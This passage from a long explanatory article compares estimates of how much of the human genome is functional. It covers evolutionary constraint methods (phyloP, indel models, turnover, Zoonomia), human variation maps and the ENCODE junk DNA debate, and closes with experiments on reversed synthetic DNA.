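| 7 | 1 in 140 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 17 | 1.2 |

The program phyloP runs a more careful version of this test that accounts for how the species are related. It reports the result on the scale in the last column, with negative scores for bases that have changed more than expected. Sullivan, Meadows and colleagues, in *Leveraging base-pair mammalian constraint to understand genetic variation and human disease*, a companion to the main Zoonomia paper, count a base as constrained if it scores at least 2.27. In this simplified example, a base could have at most six changes and still qualify. Many real bases provide less evidence than those in the example, because only 11% of the human genome aligns to 228 or more of the 240 species, and each missing species shortens the tree.

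The scores agree well with the genetic code. Among coding positions where any change would alter the amino acid, 74.1% count as constrained, compared with 18.5% of positions where all four bases give the same amino acid.

### Stretches without insertions or deletions

Testing whether selection preserves a single base requires comparing many species, because most neutral bases still match between only two, such as human and mouse. In *Genome-Wide Identification of Human Functional DNA Using a Neutral Indel Model*, Lunter, Ponting and Hein (2006) avoided this problem by studying insertions and deletions, or indels, instead of substitutions. Indels are about ten times rarer than single-base changes but often more disruptive. For example, adding one base to a gene shifts the reading of every codon after it.

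If indels occur independently and at an even rate of ρ per base, the chance that a stretch of L bases escapes them is

P(no indel in L bases) = (1 − ρ)ᴸ.

Between human and mouse, ρ is about 0.048 outside the sex chromosomes, so neutral DNA has an indel roughly every 21 bases. A stretch of 50 neutral bases has an 8.5% chance of containing no indels. The chance is about 0.7% for 100 bases and about four in ten million for 300.

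The human–mouse alignment matches this prediction almost exactly for gap-free stretches of 20 to 50 bases, but it contains far more long stretches than predicted. Bases in the surplus stretches make up about 11% of the human DNA that aligns to mouse. In ancestral repeats the figure is only 0.67%, which is good evidence that the surplus comes mainly from selection.

A stretch that contains a functional element also includes some neutral DNA, because it extends past both ends of the element to the nearest indels. *Insights into the evolution of Darwin's finches from comparative analysis*, which applies the same model to birds, corrects for this by subtracting between K and 2K bases from each stretch, where K is the average distance between neutral indels. The amount subtracted depends on how tightly functional elements cluster. With K at 21, a stretch of 150 bases would contribute between 108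 and 129 functional ones. After this correction, Lunter and colleagues estimated that 79 to 100 million bases are functional, or 2.56% to 3.25% of the genome outside its densest, most repetitive regions.

The indel model counts protected segments, so its total includes bases inside them that could change to another letter without harm, such as many third positions of codons. PhyloP leaves out most of those bases, so equal totals from the two methods don't describe the same amount of exactly specified sequence.

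### Variation among living people

Comparisons between species miss any function that arose recently in one of them. Variation among people can reveal it, because selection makes harmful variants scarcer and keeps the remaining ones rare. Chen, Francioli and colleagues (2023), in *A genomic mutational constraint map using variation in 76,156 human genomes*, used gnomAD, a public collection of human genomes, to look for such shortages. They divided the genome into windows of 1,000 bases and predicted how many variants each should contain, given the neighbours of each base, chemical marks on the DNA and features of the surrounding region. Their score, called Gnocchi, is

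Gnocchi = (expected variants − observed variants) / standard deviation of the expected number.

The map uses 390 million rare variants, about one for every eight bases, so a typical window contains about 125. If random scatter were the only noise, the standard deviation of that count would be about 11. To match the median score of protein-coding exons, 3.17, a window would have to be missing about 35 variants, or 28% of the expected number. A window whose only functional content was a 50-base binding site would lose at most about six, too few to distinguish it from its neighbours. About 3.1% of noncoding windows match the median exon. This percentage includes only windows with strong constraint, so it leaves out short or weakly constrained elements in the others.

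*The sequences of 150,119 genomes in the UK Biobank* (2022) provides a second map, drawn from British volunteers. It introduces a score called depletion rank, which orders windows of the genome by how little variation they contain. Coding exons make up only a small fraction of the most depleted regions. But a ranking can't show what fraction of the genome is constrained, because some windows would have the least variation even without selection. The collection is also far too small to test single bases. Its 585 million single-base variants are 7.0% of all possible ones, so most bases show no variation whether or not they have a function.

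### How functional sequence comes and goes

The first genome-wide estimate followed the sequencing of the mouse genome in 2002. According to Lunter and colleagues, about 5% of the human genome, or some 150 million bases, had undergone fewer single-base changes than neutral evolution would produce. This surprised people because protein-coding exons, the only large class of functional DNA then known, occupy only about 1.2% of the genome. The lower figure from the indel model still implied that more than half of functional DNA does not code for protein.

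Both estimates leave out DNA that is functional in humans but not in mice. *Massive turnover of functional sequence in human and other mammalian genomes* (Meader, Ponting and Lunter, 2010) applied the indel model to pairs of mammals and found that the amount of functional sequence two species share drops sharply as the evolutionary distance between them grows. The paper concluded that mammals gain and lose functional elements quickly, a process known as turnover, and that 200 to 300 million bases of the human genome are under constraint. These included five to eight times as many noncoding bases as coding ones.

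In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), Rands, Meader and colleagues redid this work after hearing concerns about the model's derivation and the quality of the alignments. Two errors in the derivation cancelled each other out, but bad alignments had inflated the earlier results. The new figures for pairs of species were 10% to 40% lower.

They described turnover with a simple decay curve. If two species are separated by d substitutions per neutral base, counted along both branches from their common ancestor, the functional sequence they still share is

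shared(d) = a e⁻ᵇᵈ,

where a is the amount that is functional in one species today and b is the rate of turnover. For noncoding DNA, b came to 2.48, which means that half of it turns over by the time d reaches 0.28. At the mutation rate they assumed, that takes 127 million years along one lineage. Two living species diverge along two lineages at once, so they should have half of their functional noncoding DNA in common if their last shared ancestor lived about 64 million years ago. Coding sequence is far more stable, with a half-life of about 1.3 billion years.

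Extending the curve back to d = 0 gives the amount now functional in humans. Rands and colleagues put it at 8.2% of the genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million bases. Only 2.2% has remained under constraint in both human and mouse since the two lineages separated. The rise from the early estimates therefore comes almost entirely from accounting for turnover, since a better human–mouse comparison gave a lower number.

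Rands and colleagues tested whether the apparent turnover could be an artefact, for example of distant genomes being harder to align. When they simulated evolution without turnover, the amount of shared sequence didn't fall as they had observed. They also found that DNA identified as constrained by the indel model, but missed by standard tests across all mammals, contained a disproportionate number of the regulatory elements that ENCODE had identified by biochemical experiments. Random errors would not explain this. About a quarter of the constrained total, some 70 million bases, lay outside every class of element they examined.

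The extrapolation is the weaker part of the argument. It assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time and that all the DNA in a class turns over at the same rate. If some elements are much shorter-lived than others, the true curve rises more steeply near zero than the fitted one, and 8.2% is too low. The published range covers statistical error but not this possibility.

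### Why Zoonomia produced two totals

Christmas and colleagues report that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7% of the human genome, are under constraint, and that 101 million bases, or 3.26%, are significantly constrained. Both numbers come from the same phyloP scores.

The larger one comes from comparing the distribution of scores across the genome with the distribution in ancestral repeats. If a fraction π of the genome is neutral, the proportion of the genome's bases with any given score must be at least π times the proportion in the repeats. The largest π that satisfies this at every score is an upper limit on the neutral fraction. That limit is 89.3%, so at least 10.7% of the genome must be under constraint.

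This reasoning shows how many bases are constrained, but not which ones. Suppose that 3% of all bases have scores between 1.5 and 2, compared with 1% of bases in repeats. Neutral DNA would then account for about 0.9 of the 3 percentage points, so roughly 70% of the bases in this range must be constrained. But a constrained base and a neutral base can have the same score, so classifying every base in this range as constrained would be wrong about 30% of the time.

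For the list of individual bases, Christmas and colleagues accepted a false discovery rate of 5%, so about one listed base in 20 should be neutral. When they relaxed this to 20%, the list grew to 7.56% of the genome, or about 234 million bases. Subtracting the expected errors leaves about 96 million constrained bases on the strict list and 187 million on the looser one. The evidence for the rest of the 332 million is too weak to identify them individually, either because selection on them is mild or because it has acted in only some of the species.

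About 80% of the 101 million constrained bases lie outside protein-coding exons, and half have no annotation in ENCODE's catalogue. They are still densest in coding sequence, where Sullivan and colleagues found that 57.6% of bases are constrained. They also used the genomes of more than 140,000 people to check whether constrained bases still matter in humans. Of the variants carried on at least one chromosome in 200, only 1.85% fall at constrained bases, compared with the 3.26% expected by chance. This 43% shortfall shows that selection continues at many of these positions, though it may have weakened or stopped at others.

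Published percentages for Zoonomia vary partly because the denominator varies. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) gives the larger total as 11.6% because it divides by only the 2.85 billion bases that received a score. For the same reason, the strict list is 3.53% of the genome in the preprint of Sullivan and colleagues' paper, *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, and 3.26% in the final version. The preprint also put the larger total at about 13%, so the estimate itself fell before publication. That drop is a better guide to the estimate's uncertainty than the formal confidence interval, which is just 1.9 million bases wide and reflects only which repeats were sampled.

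The same analysis gave 239 million constrained bases for the mouse and 359 million for the chimpanzee. The test found more significantly constrained bases in species with more close relatives in the alignment, so this gap isn't evidence of a difference in complexity. Christmas and colleagues say they can't determine whether the true amounts differ.

Ponting points out that 332 million is about a third higher than the central estimate of 253 million from Rands and colleagues, who included Ponting. The two estimates measure slightly different quantities. Zoonomia's total can include bases that were functional through most of mammalian history but no longer are in humans, and it will miss many that gained a function recently. The indel model's total includes freely changeable bases within protected segments. Some of these differences raise Zoonomia's total relative to the indel model's and others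 lower it, so the rough agreement is less impressive than it first appears.

### Closer relatives and weaker selection

Comparing humans only with other primates should recover some of the recent gains. Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes*, aligned nearly half of all living primate species. But primates have had only about 65 million years to diverge. The 43 primates in Zoonomia span about a tenth of the evolutionary distance that all its mammals span, and the new alignment increased this by a factor of 2.8. An estimated 16.6 changes per neutral base across all the mammals therefore implies about 4.6 across the primates. Roughly 1% of neutral bases would then show no change at all, so even a perfectly conserved base would score only about 2 and fall short of Zoonomia's cutoff. Kuderna and colleagues found 74.6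 million positions with no change in any primate, and chance would produce perhaps 30 million of these.

They therefore relied partly on phastCons, a program that pools evidence from neighbouring bases to find constrained segments. It identified 157 million bases, or 5.1% of the genome. They also report that 3.1% of bases pass a phyloP test at the conventional 5% significance level in primates, and 7.1% in mammals. The mammal figure is higher because the longer tree gives the test more power. Neither figure estimates the total, since some neutral bases pass the test and many constrained ones fail it.

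The results fit well with rapid turnover outside genes. Of the roughly 179,000 coding exons constrained in primates, only 2,178 (about 1%) were not constrained in other mammals. Of the stretches of accessible DNA where proteins can bind and regulate genes, 11% were constrained only in primates. Kuderna and colleagues tested three of these stretches in human stem cells, and for two of them, the primate version activated a gene more strongly than the mouse version.

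However, constraint that appears only in primates can reflect an older function. *Detection of weakly conserved ancestral mammalian regulatory sequences by primate comparisons* (2007) describes three regulatory elements that looked conserved only in primates. Their mouse counterparts also functioned as regulatory elements, but the sequences had changed too much for comparisons across mammals to detect them. Some apparent turnover may be old functions that tolerate a lot of sequence change.

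*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much harm new noncoding mutations do in people today. Harmful variants stay rarer than neutral ones, so the mix of rare and common variants in a type of DNA indicates what share of its mutations are harmful and how harmful they are. The researchers used nearby DNA with little biochemical activity as their neutral comparison. They counted a mutation as harmful if it lowers fitness by more than one part in 100,000.

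Di and colleagues estimate that 9.0% to 9.2% of mutations in the noncoding genome are harmful. Because this is a share of mutations, a base where only one of the three possible changes is harmful counts as a third of a base. They multiplied the share of the genome in candidate functional regions, such as enhancers, promoters and transcribed DNA (53%), by the share of mutations in those regions that are harmful (16.9% to 17.3%). The calculation counts no harmful mutations outside those regions. When they tested their method on simulated genomes, it slightly overestimated the harm, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 7.7%.

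The number of bases is less certain than the percentage. Di and colleagues give the length of the candidate regions as about 1,230 million bases, and 17% of that is about 210 million. But the candidate regions cover only 40% of the genome's 3.1 billion bases, presumably because some sequence was unsuitable for the analysis. Applying 9.1% to the whole genome gives about 280 million. Correcting both totals for bias gives a range of about 180 to 240 million.

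Most of this selection is weak, with between 79% and 85% of the harmful mutations lowering fitness by less than one part in a thousand. Chance overwhelms selection on mutations with effects much smaller than 1/N, where N is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects the population. N is around 10,000 for humans, so Di and colleagues' count includes some mutations that selection can barely remove.

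Weak selection also explains why lists of conserved bases are so incomplete. The 5% of candidate noncoding sites that are most conserved across primates contain about 17% of the harmful mutations, and the top half contains 80%. Even in the middle of the ranking, about a fifth of mutations appear to be harmful. About 91% of mutations in active enhancers are neutral, but enhancers cover so much DNA that they receive nearly as many weakly harmful mutations as the positions where a change alters a protein.

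That same breadth makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. In one set of simulations, the method understated the neutral share of mutations by about 4%. An error of four percentage points over 1,230 million bases would be about 49 million bases, a large part of the total the method is meant to measure.

### Neutral standards and uneven mutation

Every estimate in this section depends on knowing what DNA does without selection. If some ancestral repeats are functional, they have changed less than truly neutral DNA, and the comparison hides part of the constraint elsewhere. The effect on Zoonomia's total is easy to work out. If a fraction ε of the bases in the repeats is constrained, the minimum for the genome becomes

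constrained fraction ≥ 1 − 0.893 (1 − ε).

Raising ε to 5% increases the minimum from 10.7% to about 15%. But Lunter and colleagues found that only 0.67% of the bases in ancestral repeats lie in surplus gap-free stretches, and an ε of 0.67% would raise the minimum only to 11.3%. Rands and colleagues also obtained similar distances between species whether they used repeats or synonymous positions in genes as the neutral standard. Functional repeats are therefore unlikely to cause a large error, at least among the old repeats that these comparisons use.

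Uneven mutation is a more serious worry because it can make bases look constrained when they aren't. A region that mutates slowly will have few differences between species and few variants among people even if it does nothing. Ponting notes that Zoonomia's methods didn't account for known variation in the mutation rate over distances of about ten million bases. Correcting this could change which bases are classed as constrained, and its effect on the total is hard to predict.

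In *The performance of genetic-constraint metrics varies significantly across the human noncoding genome*, McHale, Goldberg and Quinlan (2026) tested maps based on human variation for errors of this kind. They checked whether the scores of about 693,000 probably neutral windows depended on features unrelated to the windows' own function. One was the proportion of G and C bases, which affects how easily DNA mutates. Another was background selection, the loss of neutral variants near harmful ones on the same chromosome. They also examined biased gene conversion, in which DNA repair favours G and C over A and T and so imitates selection.

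McHale and colleagues tested four maps, including Gnocchi and depletion rank, and all four gave misleading scores in windows with extreme values of these features. Gnocchi was the most biased, mainly because of G and C content, but it was also the best at identifying enhancers in typical windows. The maps are useful for comparing ordinary regions, but a count of windows above some threshold will include an unknown number that are merely slow to mutate. McHale and colleagues also cite an estimate by Huber and co-workers that 4.51% of the noncoding genome is under human-specific selection. That is about half of what Di and colleagues infer for noncoding mutations, so estimates based on recent human evolution still disagree.

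### DNA that matters only for its length

Some DNA might tolerate any substitution and still be needed as a spacer. If an enhancer must be a certain distance from a promoter, deleting the DNA between them could be harmful even though its sequence doesn't matter. PhyloP would classify such DNA as neutral. *Functional constraint and small insertions and deletions in the ENCODE regions* (2007) provides some support for this idea in humans. Small indels are scarcer than expected in regulatory elements, perhaps because they are more likely than single-base changes to disrupt those elements.

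Saxena and Baer (2026), in *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, make a stronger case from the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They studied six lines of worms that had each been bred for about 240 generations from one randomly chosen worm per generation, so selection had almost no opportunity to remove mutations. They compared the structural variants in these lines, which they define as changes longer than 30 bases, with those in four wild strains.

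Between genes, the laboratory lines had 11 structural variants for every 301 neutral single-base changes, and the wild strains had 11,292 for every 599,882. Relative to neutral changes, these variants were 52% as common in the wild strains as in the laboratory lines, which suggests that selection had removed about half of them. The corresponding percentages were 31% in introns and 14% in exons. Saxena and Baer argue that more of the genome may be functional than studies of substitutions suggest.

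The result for DNA between genes rests on only 11 mutations. Repeating the comparison with the wild strain least likely to cause detection errors raised the figure to 62%, and it was no longer statistically significant. A long deletion can also be harmful because it removes one short element, even if all the DNA around it is useless. The average deletion in the laboratory lines was 475 bases long, so selection against such deletions doesn't show that most of the bases they remove have a function. The worm's genome is also compact, with about a third of it in exons, compared with about 1% in humans. Random deletions between human genes should therefore hit something important much less often.

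Lunter and colleagues estimated that up to 5% of the human DNA protected from indels, or 3 to 5 million bases, may be free to vary in sequence or even under selection to change. Their method would miss spacers that only need to be roughly the right length, because those can tolerate small indels. There could be a great deal of such DNA, but it would add very little to the genome's functional information, since specifying a spacer requires only its approximate length.

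### The estimates compared

Estimates of the total now under selection in humans mostly fall between about 200 and 330 million bases. The true figure could be higher if they missed recently gained functions or very weak selection, while slow-mutating regions may have inflated some of them. None of the errors examined here is nearly large enough to bring the total close to ENCODE's 80%, or about 2.5 billion bases.

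| Estimate | What it counts | Millions of bases | Share of genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–mouse comparison, 2002 | Bases with too few substitutions since the split from mouse | about 150 | about 5% |
| Lunter and colleagues | Segments protected from indels in human and mouse | 79–100 | 2.6–3.3% |
| Meader and colleagues | Segments functional in humans, allowing for turnover | 200–300 | 6.5–10% |
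| Rands and colleagues, shared with mouse | Segments constrained in both species since they split | about 68 | 2.2% |
| Rands and colleagues, humans today | Segments functional now, by extrapolation | 220–286 | 7.1–9.2% |
| Christmas and colleagues, aggregate | Minimum number of constrained bases, not individually identified | at least 332 | at least 10.7% |
| Christmas and colleagues, individual bases | Bases identified at a 5% false discovery rate | 101 | 3.3% |
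| Kuderna and colleagues | Segments constrained across primates | 157 | 5.1% |
| Di and colleagues | Noncoding bases, weighted by the share of mutations that do harm | 210–280 (180–240 after correction) | 9.0–9.2% of noncoding mutations (7.7% after correction) |

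## Biochemical activity and the dispute over junk DNA

ENCODE's 80% comes from a different kind of evidence, a search for DNA that cells act on by copying it into RNA, binding proteins to it or packaging it in a distinctive way. The US National Human Genome Research Institute launched the project in 2003. A pilot phase covered 1% of the genome, and the full survey began in 2007, according to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*. Activity turned out to be far more widespread than constraint, and biologists have argued ever since about whether it amounts to function. At two bits per base, 80% of the genome is more than 600 MB, and the constrained part is less than 100 MB.

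### What ENCODE measured

In 2012, the ENCODE project involved 442 scientists and 24 types of experiment on 147 types of cell, according to National Geographic's *encode the rough guide to the human genome*. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) combined 1,640 data sets. In most of the experiments, researchers isolated fragments of DNA or RNA that had taken part in some event in the cell, sequenced them, and found where they matched the genome.

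The researchers detected transcription by sequencing the RNA in the cells. Most RNA copies of genes carry a chemical cap at the front end, so sequencing only the capped ends shows where copying began. This method located 62,403 start sites.

To find where a protein binds, researchers chemically fixed proteins to the DNA, broke the DNA into pieces and used an antibody to pull out one protein along with whatever was attached to it. They did this for 119 proteins across 72 cell types and found 636,336 binding regions. These cover 231 million bases, an average of about 360 bases per region.

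DNA in a cell wraps around proteins called histones to form chromatin. The enzyme DNase I cuts DNA most easily where the chromatin is open, which is often where regulatory proteins bind. ENCODE mapped 2.89 million of these open sites in 125 cell types. Within an open site, a bound protein shields a few bases from the enzyme and leaves a "footprint". The project found 8.4 million distinct footprints in 41 cell types.

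The last large group of experiments mapped up to 12 kinds of chemical marks on the histones in 46 cell types. Some marks are typical of active promoters and enhancers, others of genes that the cell is transcribing, and others of DNA that the cell keeps switched off.

### How the total reached 80%

The 2012 paper defined a functional element as a segment that encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA, or shows "a reproducible biochemical signature". A base counted towards the total if it lay inside such a segment in at least one cell type. The storage capacities below are for a genome of 3.1 billion bases.

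| What counts as functional | Share of genome | Storage capacity (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Any ENCODE element | 80.4% | 623 |
| Transcribed into RNA | 62% | 481 |
| Histone marks | 56.1% | 435 |
| Any element except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% | 343 |
| Open chromatin or protein-binding regions | 19.4% | 150 |
| Open chromatin | 15.2% | 118 |
| Protein-binding regions | 8.1% | 63 |
| Binding motifs or footprints | 8.5% | 66 |
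| Protein-coding exons | 1.2% | 9 |

The choice of assay alone changes the estimated functional share of the genome nearly tenfold, from 80.4% to 8.5%. The lower figure uses the definition the consortium called its most conservative, which counts only footprints and motifs, the short sequences that particular proteins recognise.

Transcription contributes most to the 80% total, and much of it comes from introns. Protein-coding genes cover 39.5% of the genome from promoter to end, so transcribing every known gene in full would account for almost half of the total. Known exons make up only 5.5% of the transcribed bases.

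The rule that one cell type is enough also raises the total. Suppose that random activity touched 1% of the genome in each cell type, at different places each time. Across n cell types it would cover

1 − 0.99ⁿ

of the genome, which is 77% for 147 cell types. Real open chromatin is much less scattered than this. It takes up about 1% of the genome in a typical cell type, so independent noise would have covered more than 70% over 125 types, compared with the 15.2% that ENCODE found. The same sites open repeatedly, so most of them can't be measurement errors. They could still be useless, because a sequence that attracts a protein by accident will tend to attract it in any cell that makes the protein.

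In *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014), Kellis, Wold and colleagues, all members of ENCODE, examined the effect of thresholds. By then the project had detected RNA from about 75% of the genome, but much of it was very scarce. For the type of RNA whose abundance they could estimate, 70% of the coverage came from RNA present at less than about one copy per cell. The signals in many assays vary in strength by a factor of ten or more. Regions with stronger signals are generally better conserved, but the choice of threshold is largely a matter of judgement.

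Binding experiments also have coarse resolution. They identify regions several hundred bases long, although the motif inside is typically only 6 to 15 bases. The motifs are much more constrained than the bases around them. Predicted enhancers have a median length of about 600 bases, and perhaps only a few of those bases determine what an enhancer does.

### Junk DNA and the two meanings of function

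The idea that most of the genome does nothing is older than genome sequencing. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes early calculations from population genetics that put the number of human genes at about 30,000, with an upper limit of 40,000. An average protein weighs about 50,000 daltons, which corresponds to roughly 450 amino acids, or 1,350 bases of coding sequence. Thirty thousand genes of that length would need about 40 million bases, or 1.3% of the genome. Biologists also knew that much of the rest was repetitive and that transposable elements made up a large part of it.

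The geneticist Susumu Ohno popularised the term "junk DNA" in 1972. *Identifying and Characterizing Regulatory Sequences in the Human Genome* credits Ohno with an early estimate that genes and promoters make up only 6% of the genome. Ohno based his case partly on how many harmful mutations a species can bear.

"Junk DNA" and "noncoding DNA" have always meant different things, though news reports often equate them. *The Case for Junk DNA* points out that biologists had known for decades that some noncoding sequences, such as promoters and enhancers, have important roles. Finding another useful enhancer is therefore not evidence against junk DNA unless useful sequences turn out to fill most of the genome.

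The word "function" has two established meanings in biology. A sequence's selected-effect function is the effect that natural selection has favoured, which explains why the sequence is still there. Its causal role is what it does. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* gives the example of a car hitting a pedestrian. If every effect were a function, the car's hood would have the function of injuring the pedestrian, and the pedestrian would have the function of denting the hood.

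ENCODE's 2012 definition comes closest to the causal-role definition, since it requires activity but no history of selection. National Geographic reported that the biologist Michael Eisen dismissed the resulting figure as "meaningless". Causal roles are still useful to study, because a doctor who wants to know how a mutation causes disease needs to know what the DNA does in a cell, whether or not selection preserved it. The problem was using the broad definition to answer the narrower question of whether most of the genome is junk.

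### Activity can arise by chance

The critics' first argument is that some biochemical activity does a cell very little harm and will happen whether or not it is useful. Motifs are short enough to occur by chance. In a random genome as long as ours, counting both strands, a particular 6-base sequence should occur about 1.5 million times, an 8-base sequence about 95,000 times, and a 10-base sequence about 6,000 times. The real numbers are higher because most proteins bind to several versions of their motif.

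Kellis and colleagues accept much of this. They give the example of GATA1, a protein that certain enhancers need in developing red blood cells. It also binds many other places that have no detectable enhancer activity. They make a similar point about RNA, arguing that a cell would need resource-intensive proofreading machinery to prevent every stray transcript.

Experiments that reduce the levels of regulatory proteins support the same view. *The Functional Consequences of Variation in Transcription Factor Binding* counts an interaction between a protein and DNA as functional if it has an effect that an experiment can detect. The researchers reduced the levels of 59 such proteins, one at a time, in a line of human blood cells. Only a small proportion of the genes near a protein's binding sites changed their activity. A second protein may take over at some of the other genes, so the result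 doesn't prove that all the remaining sites are useless.

The ENCODE Project Consortium did have evidence that some of the activity matters. Motifs bound by a protein were more constrained, and varied less among people, than equally suitable unbound motifs. The consortium also examined 104 million non-repetitive bases found only in primates, where comparisons across all mammals can't detect selection. ENCODE elements covered 65% of these bases. Variants inside the elements tended to be rarer than variants outside, which suggests that selection has been removing some variants from the elements.

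But selection on a minority of the elements is enough to produce a difference between averages. The consortium concluded that an "appreciable proportion" of its unconstrained elements had functions specific to primates or humans, and that the rest were probably neutral. It therefore already allowed in its 2012 paper that some of the DNA it called functional had no effect on fitness.

### Function decays without selection

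Dan Graur and colleagues made the second argument in *On the immortality of television sets* (2013), the most combative of the critiques. Mutation never stops, so a sequence whose exact bases matter will eventually break unless selection removes the broken copies. If 80% of the genome is functional and less than 10% is under purifying selection, then at least 70% must have functions that no mutation can damage. Graur and colleagues compared this to expecting an abandoned television set to keep working for millions of years.

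The reply is that tests for constraint miss real functions, especially recent ones and those whose sequence changes quickly. Kellis and colleagues illustrate this with a site near the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Proteins that bind there help switch off the fetal version of haemoglobin in adults. The site shows almost no constraint across mammals, partly because this switch exists only in primates, and it also fails the standard test for enhancers.

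This is a good reason not to call a stretch of DNA useless just because it lacks constraint. It is a much weaker defence of the 80% figure, because the estimates by Rands and colleagues and by Di and colleagues allow for recent gains of function and are still less than a tenth of the genome.

In *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, Mattick and Dinger (2013) call the argument from conservation circular, because it measures constraint against old transposable elements, which it assumes have no function.

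If a fraction ε of the bases in those repeats is constrained, Zoonomia's minimum becomes 1 − 0.893(1 − ε), so ε would have to be about 78% for the minimum to reach 80%. But insertions and deletions fall in old repeats almost exactly as chance predicts, and Rands and colleagues got similar distances between species when they used synonymous positions in genes as the standard. It is hard to see how more than three-quarters of the bases in these repeats could be under selection and leave so little trace.

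Mattick and Dinger also argue that regulatory DNA is far more flexible than protein-coding DNA, so its sequence can change a great deal without losing its function. This is true of some enhancers. This flexibility makes it easier to reconcile a large amount of functional DNA with weak constraint, but it also lowers the functional information per base.

### Genome size and complexity

Genome size has little to do with how complex an organism appears, an observation known as the C-value paradox. A pufferfish has about an eighth as much DNA as a human, an onion about five times as much, and some lungfish tens of times as much. Genome sizes among flowering plants vary about a thousandfold, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*.

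In *Is junk DNA bunk?* (2013), W. Ford Doolittle imagined repeating ENCODE's survey on pufferfish and lungfish. If both had about as many elements as humans, then most lungfish DNA would be doing nothing, and it would be odd to insist that humans are different. If the number of elements rose with genome size, then either lungfish need vastly more regulation than humans do, or most of the elements don't matter much.

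Mattick and Dinger reply that polyploidy (having extra whole sets of chromosomes) and varying amounts of repetitive DNA, whose significance is unknown, explain some of the largest genomes. Many plants are polyploid, but the onion is an ordinary diploid. Appealing to repetitive DNA leaves the paradox mostly unresolved, because that is the DNA the critics think is junk.

The paradox doesn't show how much of the human genome is useless, because any one species could have unusually little useless DNA, as the pufferfish apparently does. But roughly half of human DNA is recognisable as repeats, so there is no sign that humans are such a species.

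In an interview with Jane Gitschier, *The Philosophical Approach*, Doolittle attributed the disagreement to many molecular biologists' assumption that every base is there for a reason, much as people once believed that God makes no junk. Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped plan ENCODE, told Scientific American that the genome looks more like a "glorious mess" than a perfect machine. In *The ENCODE project* (2013), Eddy faulted both the project's publicity for suggesting that the textbooks were wrong and one of the critiques for being so vitriolic that reporters wrote about its tone instead of its substance.

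### Random, reversed and foreign DNA

ENCODE had no negative control, meaning a sample of DNA known to have no function, so nobody knew how much activity to expect from meaningless sequence. Eddy also proposed putting millions of bases of random DNA into human cells and running ENCODE's assays on it, which could settle part of the dispute. Any activity in the random DNA would be the background level that natural DNA has to exceed to count as evidence of function.

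Nobody has yet done this at full size, but Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) came closer than anyone before in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*. They reversed a stretch of 100,667 bases around the human gene *HPRT1*, without swapping each base for its partner. GATTACA becomes ACATTAG, which doesn't appear on either strand of the original. Reversal destroys the gene and its regulatory elements but keeps the proportions of the four bases and the pattern of repeats. The team built the reversed version from 28 synthetic pieces and put it into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells, with the normal human version for comparison.

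Yeast cells transcribed both versions about as heavily as their own genome, which is packed with genes, and both versions had around three times as many transcription start sites per 100,000 bases as yeast DNA has on average. To test whether the transcripts could be useful, the researchers inserted a gene for making the nutrient histidine at eight of the start sites, four in each version. All eight strains could then grow without added histidine. Neither version had evolved to work in yeast, so these promoters had arisen by accident.

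The mouse cells transcribed the normal human gene correctly, but the reversed DNA showed no open chromatin and no marks of active transcription at either of the two places where the team inserted it. Each sample contained zero to four RNA fragments that matched the reversed DNA, compared with 10 to 30 for a typical gene-free stretch of mouse DNA of the same length.

Reversing the DNA had created an unusually large number of CG pairs, which can attract the cell's silencing machinery, and the reversed DNA carried a repressive histone mark. The researchers therefore made a third version without CG pairs. It lacked the repressive mark but was still silent.

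Meaningless DNA in a mammalian cell was transcribed less than natural DNA between genes, which is a problem for a simple version of the noise argument. Some of the natural transcription must have other causes. These could include real regulatory elements, but also old transposable elements, many of which arrived with their own promoters. Camellato and colleagues suggest that much low-level transcription across the genome may be an artefact or experimental noise, and that transcription well above that level may be functional.

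Although the reversed DNA produced almost no RNA, the experiment also undermines ENCODE's definition of function. The DNA reproducibly carried H3K27me3, a repressive mark that ENCODE mapped, at both insertion sites. Under the 2012 definition, a region rich in this mark counts as a functional element, so the reversed DNA would qualify even though a laboratory had just made it by writing a gene backwards.

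One locus in one cell type is a small sample. Stem cells may allow less activity from random DNA than other cells do. In fruit flies, short random sequences mostly do nothing in early embryos but can act as enhancers later in development. Long noncoding RNAs occur about once per 50,000 to 100,000 bases in the human genome, so a single stretch of 100,000 bases could easily lack a rare accidental promoter.

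Other studies found similar results in yeast. Camellato and colleagues cite work in which yeast actively transcribed an 18,000-base random sequence, a 244,000-base sequence that encodes computer data, and human and bacterial chromosomes. Luthra and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, found that yeast transcribed more than 99% of the bases in DNA with no evolutionary history in yeast.

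For human cells, Luthra and colleagues used computer models to predict chromatin activity from sequence. The models predicted that activity would be common in shuffled DNA and about as specific to particular cell types as activity in natural DNA. That weakens Mattick and Dinger's case, which relies heavily on how precisely RNA production varies between tissues. A random sequence that happens to contain a motif for a liver protein will be active mainly in the liver. The models rarely predicted very strong activity in shuffled DNA, so strength is better evidence of selection than specificity. These predictions may be unreliable, however, because the models were trained on natural DNA.

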